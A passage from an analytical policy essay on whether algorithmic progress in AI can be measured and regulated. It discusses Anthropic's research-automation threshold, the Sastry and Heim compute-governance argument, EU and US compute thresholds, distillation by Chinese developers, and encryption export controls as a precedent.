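Because the test combines compute with algorithms, it can miss a large change in either. Suppose compute and algorithms were each improving 3× a year, then a chip shortage stopped compute from growing while algorithmic progress rose to 9× a year. Algorithms would be improving twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but the combined rate would still be 9×, and Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026. It reasons that if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue at the same pace.

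If the company's method exaggerates every year's progress by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the error cancels out when the company compares two rates, but not when it reports a single rate. The company still has to decide what progress would have looked like without AI, and that gets harder as AI does more of the research.

Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In April 2026, it clarified that it meant a doubling of aggregate progress, not of researchers' productivity, because the earlier wording could have meant either. The two differ because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce progress twice as fast. After another revision in July, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already had difficulty applying a lower threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it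 judged that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet that lower threshold, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### What an outside reviewer can check

Outsiders see only some of the evidence behind these judgements. Anthropic may remove details of its models and training methods from the public versions of its risk reports, though it discloses when it does. It plans to show nearly complete versions to outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and may criticize it publicly. But the reviewers can't reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. They could therefore say whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk seemed sound, but probably couldn't publish the numbers needed to calculate its rate of algorithmic progress.

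Anthropic also has a security reason for secrecy. Its 2023 policy called for limiting access to training techniques even among employees, so that dangerous models would be harder to copy. Detailed evidence of how much compute each technique saves would help regulators but also anyone trying to catch up, and proposals for compulsory disclosure have to deal with that conflict.

Outside review is also mostly optional. Anthropic says it will work towards regular reviews, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance, can request one. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The requirement therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment of a measure it finds difficult to apply.

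## The argument that algorithms are harder to regulate than compute

Many people who work on AI governance think governments can regulate computing power much more easily than algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for this view by comparing the inputs to an AI system. Measurement is a smaller part of its argument than the range of estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.1× to 300× a year, might suggest. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and a summary by four of them, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung et al.), calls it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

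### Four properties of compute

The paper argues that four properties make compute suitable for regulation. It is detectable, since a large training cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML makes.

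Sastry and colleagues rate four inputs on each property:

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

They give algorithms, in which they include model designs and training methods, the lowest rating for detectability and excludability but a "medium" for quantifiability. When they discuss quantifiability, they contrast compute with talent rather than with algorithms. The "medium" seems high if a regulator needs to tell a 1.5× gain from a 2× gain, but reasonable if it only needs the order of magnitude.

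Proponents argue mainly that algorithms are harder to regulate because people can copy them. A company can keep a method private, but once it publishes the method, others can download and share it at almost no cost, even if the company later removes the original. Patents, contracts and criminal law limit copying imperfectly, especially across borders, and they may mostly restrain people who obey the law. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Measurement wasn't the obstacle, because officials knew exactly which algorithm they wanted to control.

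Sastry and colleagues expected leading AI companies to become more secretive, and noted that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Secrecy slows copying, but it also makes it harder for a regulator to learn which methods companies use.

### From measurement to a numerical rule

Sastry and colleagues observe that regulators can more easily promote, limit or deter an activity they can measure. Turning this into an argument against numerical rules on algorithms takes several premises:

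1. A numerical rule needs a quantity to limit and a unit for it.
2. If the quantity is an improvement, the rule also needs a baseline.
3. The regulator needs a way to observe whether people comply.
4. Two competent inspectors who examine the same case need to reach the same verdict nearly every time.
5. Existing measures of algorithmic progress don't meet these requirements for individual training methods.
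6. Therefore, governments can't yet regulate individual training methods reliably by number.

Suppose again that a law requires a licence for training methods that give more than a 2× gain, and that it covers using a method as well as publishing it.

The law can state its limit as a compute-equivalent gain, but someone has to decide what counts as one method. Four changes that each give 1.2× would together give about 2.07× if their effects multiplied, and a developer could present them as four methods that each need no licence. If the law instead combined all changes since a fixed date, a developer already at 1.95× would need a licence for its next trivial improvement.

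The baseline is a bigger problem, because the measured gain depends on which older method is used for comparison and how well it was tuned. The law could specify a reference method, a test and an amount of compute. Inspectors would then have a clear procedure, but the result would apply only to that test. A method that saves compute only in huge training runs could pass the test and need no licence, and testing it at full scale might require the training run the regulator wants to control.

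Compliance is hard to observe because a 25-megawatt cluster looks much the same from outside whichever optimizer it runs. An inspector would have to read the code and know what to look for. Developers also usually learn how large a gain is by trying the method, so the law would have to allow unlicensed experiments. By the time an experiment showed a gain above 2×, the whole research team would know how to reproduce it.

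Suppose a method has a true gain of 1.5× and inspectors' measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each inspector has about a 24% chance of measuring a gain above 2×. Two inspectors working independently would disagree about whether the gain exceeds 2× about 36% of the time. Errors of this size are plausible, since differences in tuning and scale have changed measured gains by more than a factor of 1.5 in published experiments.

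The fifth premise therefore looks right for now, mostly because of the baseline and the disagreement between inspectors. But the conclusion applies only to numerical rules on individual methods, so governments might still regulate algorithms in other ways.

### Copying matters more than measurement

The argument treats three separate problems as one: regulators can't measure algorithms well, can't easily see who uses them, and can't stop people from copying them. Imagining these problems solved one at a time shows how much each matters.

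A regulator that could measure algorithmic gains perfectly would know which methods need a licence, but it still couldn't recall a published paper or tell which of thousands of computers were running the method. If a method worked only on a rare machine, the regulator could control the machine even if nobody could measure the gain. ASML's lithography machines are a real example of equipment without which valuable knowledge is hard to use.

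Hidden use is easier to fix than copying, at least among the few companies that train the largest models. A government could place inspectors in those companies and require access to their code, which would be intrusive but wouldn't need a scientific breakthrough. Inspection would do nothing about a method that had already reached a company in another country. Copying is therefore probably the main reason algorithms are harder to regulate than compute, and the difficulty of measuring them matters mainly if the rule has to be numerical.

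Nuclear weapons show that regulation can still work when information is copied. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research which found that information about weapon design often wasn't enough to build a bomb, because a country also needed enriched uranium. Similarly, a training method is of limited use to someone without enough chips. But better training methods reduce the number of chips needed far more than better bomb designs reduce the amount of uranium needed. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, a published method would be far more useful to people with few chips than a bomb design is to people without uranium.

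### How much followers gain from leaders

Estimates of how quickly methods spread tend to focus on the United States and China. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examines what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. It describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data months later at a much lower price. They can also steal secrets, read blog posts, or hear about ideas at parties.

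ChinaTalk combines three numbers to estimate that China is 6–7 months behind the US and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. These gaps are measured by public releases, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because US companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

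Converting a compute advantage into months requires a rate of progress. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, the leaders' effective compute must be growing about 13× a year. At 9× a year, the combined rate in Anthropic's 2026 illustration, the same advantage would be worth about 15 months. At 35× a year, Anthropic's 2025 estimate, it would be worth about 9 months. So an estimate of what followers gain depends on the same uncertain rate that makes algorithms hard to regulate by number.

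If algorithmic efficiency improves 13× a year, the 6.5 months that China recovers through distillation equal about a fourfold increase in compute. That is consistent with the guess in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that training on the leading models' outputs makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

A bigger limitation is that the IFP estimate provides little information about algorithms themselves. The 13-month lead from compute alone seems to be based on the assumption that both countries have equally good methods, which is roughly what we would expect if methods already spread freely. If Chinese developers had to rediscover every American method, they might be much further behind than 13–14 months. Distillation also copies what a model can do without necessarily revealing how its developer trained it. ChinaTalk suspects that the other channels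 raise the total benefit slightly above 6.5 months.

Other estimates are similar but may not be independent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and quotes an estimate from Saif Khan, who has also written for IFP, that it could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates a gap of about nine months if the US curbs both distillation and Chinese access to rented chips.

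Other evidence shows more directly that methods spread. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Some used several times less training compute than o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and just knowing that a rival has succeeded can persuade a company to put more effort into the same problem.

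Still, copying takes time and compute. Even a company that learned of a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Leaders also copy followers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese companies with leading the world in efficiency research, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a publicly documented and more efficient form of attention.

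A licensing law that kept a method secret would therefore probably delay its spread by months rather than years. The delay could be worthwhile if the government used it to prepare. The law might also reduce the US lead less than critics fear, because if American companies couldn't use a restricted method, their rivals would have weaker American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies could find better methods themselves, but the author doubts they would do so faster than companies with more compute to test ideas.

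AI companies have more control over distillation than over ideas. Their models run on their own servers, so they can close the accounts used for distillation, but former employees still remember training methods. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models. The American companies treated such campaigns as breaches of contract. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that newer defences have cut the amount of data collected by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

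Governments could also try to slow the discovery of new algorithms by limiting compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining them with legal rules. Caps on large training runs might even speed up that progress. Sastry and colleagues point out that such caps give developers another reason to look for more efficient algorithms, although the incentive is already strong.

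### Regulation by named list

Regulators control many dangerous things by name. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers specific chemicals and their precursors, and the US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents. An inspector doesn't have to calculate how much more dangerous one pathogen is than another. A law could similarly require a licence for a particular optimizer, or for reinforcement learning on hacking tasks.

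Governments could regulate algorithms by listing specific methods, which is a good objection to any claim that they need measurements to do so. A list requires no unit or baseline, and two inspectors could agree that a program uses a listed method even if they disagreed about how much compute the method saves. Experts would still have to judge which methods belong on the list, but they could consider evidence of danger other than a method's efficiency.

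Algorithms are harder to list than chemicals, though, because a chemical has a fixed structure, and a programmer can change a training method slightly and keep most of its benefit. For example, researchers improved Muon by adding one short step, and a law that named Muon would have to specify whether it also covered the new version. Developers could easily avoid a narrow definition, but a broader one could cover a lot of harmless research.

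Lists also go out of date. Sastry and colleagues warn that a list can become too loose if it omits a new technology, or too strict if it restricts something already easy to obtain. US law requires a review of the select agents list at least every two years, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules at least every year. Lists of training methods might need even more frequent review.

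If a regulator published the list, competitors would learn that any secret method on it was worth reproducing. If the regulator showed the list only to licensed developers, everyone else could violate the law without knowing it, and each developer with access could leak it.

A list may work better when it names a use or a type of data. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. Officials had to identify the data and count the operations, but not measure an algorithm's efficiency. Neither kind of list prevents copying, so the list objection answers the part of the argument about measurement but little of the rest.

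### Making developers disclose their own figures

A government could also order AI companies to report the gains they measure internally, often at scales that outsiders can't afford to test. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends giving the government and the public more visibility into automated AI research, and proposes thresholds for when that research becomes dangerous.

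Disclosure would improve the evidence, but it wouldn't make different companies' figures comparable. Two companies could honestly report 1.3× and 2.5× for the same method because they used different baselines, and a licensing law would favor the company with the lower figure. Reports would be more useful for tracking one company over time, provided it kept using the same tests.

The details regulators want would also be valuable to spies. Sastry and colleagues note that some of these details may be known to only a few employees, and that sharing them creates more opportunities for leaks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as an open research question, which algorithmic secrets most need protection. A regulator could reduce the risk by inspecting records at the company and keeping no copies, or by asking whether a method exists without asking how it works. It would then have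 less evidence to challenge the company's account.

### Rough bounds and imprecise compute counts

A rule may not need exact measurements, since speed limits work even though speedometers aren't perfect. A regulator could set the threshold well above the range where measurement errors matter. The imagined licensing law, for example, might raise its threshold from 2× to 100×. That would make the rule easier to apply, but it would cover almost nothing at the time a regulator had to decide, because hardly any individual method has shown a 100× gain in a controlled experiment. Even the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM was under 30×.

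Rough estimates of the overall pace of progress are more useful. A government can conclude that it should review a compute threshold often without knowing whether efficiency improves 3× or 10× a year.

Comparing algorithms with compute can also make compute seem easier to measure exactly than it is. Sastry and colleagues say that hardware is fairly simple to measure, but that methods for measuring the compute used to train a particular model aren't yet fully standardized. Officials also have to choose what to count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) contrasts counting only pretraining compute with counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. The wider count would be more intrusive because regulators would have to learn what companies were using their chips for. More generally, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policies based on controlling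 compute assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

Despite these weaknesses, physics limits how wrong a compute count can be. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision Sastry and colleagues use, so 10,000 of them could perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The total would be 2.3 × 10^25 at 30% of peak speed and 4.6 × 10^25 at 60%. An inspector who knew only that the speed was in this range could be wrong by a factor of two and still know that the run exceeded 10^25. Less precise arithmetic raises the ceiling by an amount listed in the chip's specifications. No comparable ceiling exists for how much compute a new algorithm can save.

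Measurement errors also matter less for compute because training runs differ by many powers of ten. A twofold error changes the classification only of runs near the threshold, although developers may deliberately aim just below it. Most measured gains from individual algorithmic methods are between 1× and 2×, so at a licensing threshold of 2×, a twofold error could change the classification of nearly all of them.

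## How laws based on training compute deal with better algorithms

A law that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute doesn't require anyone to measure an algorithm. But legislators choose the threshold because they expect models above it to have certain capabilities, and better algorithms change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Legislators therefore still need some idea of how fast algorithms improve to decide where to set the threshold and how often to move it.

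### A threshold after three years

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute it would take in three years at three published rates of algorithmic progress: 3× a year from regressions on published models, 10× from Anson Ho's guess, and 60× from Scher's weighted mean. The figures in the last column are for chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Hardware for the training run |
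|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 H100s for 90 days |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120 H100s for 90 days |
| 10× | 10^22 FLOP | three or four H100s for 90 days |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | one H100 for a day and a half |

The figure in the last row is hard to believe, because it is about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, if GPT-2 trained on roughly 100 billion tokens. A rate of progress that high probably can't last for three years.

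Still, the drift so far has been large. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It was also the first to reach an index score of 20 in Scher's data, and the compute needed for that score fell about 150-fold over the next 28 months. A developer can now match GPT-4 on that index while staying far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### More developers reach old capabilities, and leaders reach new ones

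Cheaper training has two consequences, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the access effect and the performance effect. They start from the money a developer spends on compute, i. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either change lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance achievable on a given budget (the performance effect). For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

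Their main illustration has three developers with large, medium and small budgets. The first to reach a new capability is the one with the large budget. The others reach it later, by which time the leader has moved on to something better. If budgets stay constant and everyone gets the same improvements at once, the delay is

years of delay = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly gain)

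A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, 2 years behind at 10× and 1.1 years behind at 60×. With a hundred-thousandth of the leader's compute, the developer is 10.5, 5 and 2.8 years behind at the same rates.

Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. The real delay may be longer, because leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret. It may also be much shorter if a leader publishes a model's parameters or a spy steals them, because followers then don't have to train their own model.

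In this model, the same shift in the curve produces both the access effect and the performance effect, but one can be larger than the other. The access effect depends on catch-up progress, which is probably faster than the frontier progress behind the performance effect.

A performance advantage also doesn't help if the weaker model is already dangerous enough. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models for defence, such as by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. But they warn that a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat worse model. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

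### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

If a law is meant to give the government an early look at new capabilities, the performance effect matters most. The threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute, or the law will cover more and more models that are no longer new. For a law meant to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous capability without oversight, the access effect matters most, and the threshold should fall as fast as the compute needed to build that capability. Because these aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions, a single threshold can't serve both for long.

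Raising the threshold shortens the time for which the law covers a given capability. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the threshold. This is how long it would take before someone else could match that model without crossing the line:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold stays fixed | Threshold rises 4.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 7 months |
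| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

A threshold that rises 4.5× a year roughly keeps pace with the growth of frontier training compute. If algorithms improve 3× a year, it covers a given capability for less than half as long as a fixed threshold would. If they improve 60× a year, raising the threshold makes little difference because coverage is short either way.

The European Union's AI Act seems aimed at the frontier. It defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act calls for updating the threshold to account for algorithmic improvements but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. If the aim were to cover a fixed level of capability, these improvements would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the definition suggests raising it as frontier models grow.

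### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross this threshold, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

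A model below the threshold can face the same duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. This matters because a developer with unusually good algorithms could train one of the best models in the world with less than 10^25 FLOP.

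The Commission also uses a lower figure to identify general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, it treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute, combined with the ability to generate text, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The capability that this figure corresponds to also changes as algorithms improve, though reaching it triggers lighter duties.

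*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed technical work on the 10^25 figure. The European Commission (2025) released it that October with five other outside studies, none of which represents its official position. The study recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they weigh this against the limited number of staff who can evaluate models and the possibility that society adapts to a capability that was once risky.

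They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower figure would also cover old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently. They mention that a law could avoid this by applying the lower figure only to models trained after a certain date, but they consider this a significant complication.

The case for raising the threshold depends partly on training compute growing faster than algorithms are improving. With compute growing 4–5× a year, that is true if algorithms improve 3× a year but false if they improve 10×. Erben and colleagues say the measurements are very uncertain and that experiments at the scale of frontier models are too expensive for most researchers. They ask whether regulators could fund their own ablation studies. That seems like a good idea even if the results only narrow the range, since regulators setting the threshold currently have to rely on studies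 that disagree about which is growing faster.

They also worry that developers could stop training new base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training that takes little compute, which would make compute thresholds useless as an early warning. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but the early reasoning models are at least a partial example. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for those models, the same kind of post-training could bring a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP to a total of 9.6 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. On some tests, the model would perform as if it had been trained with 8 × 10^25. It would also use more compute for each answer, which the threshold doesn't count.

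### Who has asked for a change

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025). The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, without new legislation. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note. By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

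The same internal note reportedly gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that meant no decision on them in 2026. If the Commission raises the threshold and leaves those criteria for later, it will have fewer models to examine but also less guidance for finding efficient models below the threshold. The lack of guidance becomes a bigger problem the faster algorithms improve.

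Limited staffing makes a higher threshold attractive. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007. In a year, 36 people could spend nearly a year and a half of one person's time on each of 25 models, but less than a week on each of 2,007.

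### Counting compute when methods change

Better methods also make it less clear which compute to count. Under a recital in the AI Act, which helps people interpret the law, the total should include compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out, because developers can reuse it for other models and auditors often can't tell which model wrote it. They would count a teacher model's calculations only if these are specific to the student model being trained. They would not count the teacher's own training if the teacher is used only for those calculations.

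This rule is practical, but it gives distilled models low compute counts. Suppose a developer uses a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP to write the training text for a student, then trains the student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Erben and colleagues' approach, only the student's own training counts, so it falls below the current threshold even if it can do most of what the teacher can. Including the teacher's training would put the student far above the threshold, but regulators would then need to know where every developer's data came from.

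Errors in adding up ordinary training compute are small by comparison. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the developer may have under-reported it. But better algorithms would also make a model perform unusually well for its compute. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within a single company, so a developer could report a tenth of its true compute and still look like an ordinary efficient developer.

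### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering factors such as how early a developer can tell that the law applies and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Officials can't change the threshold themselves, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

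That process is slower than the Commission's, but it is harder to use quietly to favour local companies. The revenue test also shows that the law targets leading companies. A small group that reproduced a dangerous model three years later would escape the strictest duties even if the legislature lowered the compute threshold.

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. A later agreement with the governor brought the act closer to California's. The separate limit for distilled models was a sensible response to one kind of algorithmic progress, but the capability developers can reach under a limit in dollars grows faster than under a limit in operations, because chips get cheaper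 too. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, the capability that costs $5 million today will cost about $85,000 in three years.

### Hooker's objection and the defence of a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are a short-sighted way to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly. She argued that better data, fine-tuning and more computation when the model is used all improve models without adding much to training compute. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, which did worse on a public leaderboard than the much smaller Llama 3 8B from 2024.

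The example is weaker than the models' sizes suggest. Falcon had over 20 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took only about five times as much training compute. That is still a large difference for two models released about seven months apart, and it supports her view that a model above a threshold can be worse than one below it.

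Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concede much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), the main defence of compute thresholds. They see a threshold as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, after which regulators can test what the models do. Compute has an advantage here because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore think it is misguided to ask whether compute thresholds or capability thresholds are better, since capability thresholds can supplement compute thresholds.

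The first-filter defence is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a regulator can test those models and exempt them. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines unless there is another way to find them. A threshold is likely to miss some dangerous models even without any drift, since the 41-fold spread within a single company equals more than three years of progress at 3× a year. The defence therefore works much better for a law like the EU's, which includes a separate power to designate models, than for a law with only a compute threshold.

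Heim and Koessler also call effective compute "a highly promising metric". In principle, a threshold in effective compute wouldn't need adjusting as algorithms improve, but a regulator would have to measure algorithmic progress to use it. Even Anthropic has dropped effective compute as a trigger for testing its own models.

These defences are less independent than they look, because Heim co-wrote both the Pilz and Erben studies and the best-known argument for regulating compute. But he and his co-authors say in all three of their papers in this section that compute thresholds need other tools alongside them.

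### Whether better algorithms could end control through compute

Reporting rules can still work when their compute thresholds become somewhat outdated, but a ban on dangerous training runs has less room for error. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers an international agreement under which states would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let people keep using existing models. Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe.

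Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could fix some other problems, such as a flaw in their monitoring equipment. He doesn't say when this progress would make the ban unworkable, but a few assumptions give a rough idea of how much it would take. Suppose training a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today, and states don't monitor clusters of up to 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall 5,000-fold for such a cluster to train the model in that time. For a single consumer chip a quarter as fast as an H100, it would have to fall about 320,000-fold.

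| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 16 H100s are enough | Until one consumer chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 13 years | 20 years |
| 3× | 8 years | 12 years |
| 10× | 4 years | 6 years |
| 60× | 2 years | 3 years |

The result depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the starting point. If a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^27, states gain about two years at 3× a year and about seven months at 60×. Better chips would shorten all these times, as would distributed training, in which people combine many small clusters over the internet. At 3× a year, combining 100 clusters of 16 chips would bring the date forward by about four years.

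The faster rates probably don't apply while the ban is working, because they measure catch-up progress, and if no one has trained a dangerous model, there is nothing to catch up with. A cap on training runs might also slow algorithmic progress, since many past gains came from methods that work best at large scale. Forethought's figures for developers whose compute stayed constant at 10^18 FLOP imply about 1.9× a year, which is why the table includes that rate. Researchers might progress faster than that under a cap if they focused on methods that suit small training runs.

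If someone trains a dangerous model and others can use it, catch-up rates become relevant, but controlling existing copies is a more immediate problem for the ban. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on a single cluster of only a few chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

Barnett's argument holds whether algorithms improve slowly or quickly, but it is less urgent if they improve slowly. At 60× a year, governments would have to set up the whole system almost immediately, and it might last only a couple of years. At 2× or 3×, it could last for a decade. Barnett recommends acting early because governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Most of what he wants now, such as recording where AI chips are and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, can be done without knowing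 the rate. He thinks a ban meant to last more than a few months would also need limits on research into better algorithms, which would be much harder to enforce.

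## Controls on algorithms: precedents and proposals

### Key length as a legal limit

The best-known attempt to control algorithms concerned encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. During the 1990s, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but they generally needed a licence for anything stronger. From the end of 1996, the government also allowed 56-bit keys if a company promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

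A key is a string of zeros and ones, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would take this long to try them all:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Officials could find the key length in a program's code or documentation. They didn't need an older program for comparison, and two inspectors would get the same number. The limit went out of date as computers got faster, but one extra bit offsets each doubling in speed, so officials could calculate how much to raise it.

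Key length is an imperfect measure, since a badly designed encryption method can be easy to break even with a long key. But training methods have no comparable measure. An inspector can't tell from the code alone how much compute an optimizer such as Muon saves.

### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his source code (the human-readable text of a program) or his instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. The department then conceded that the paper needed no licence, but still required one for the code and the instructions.

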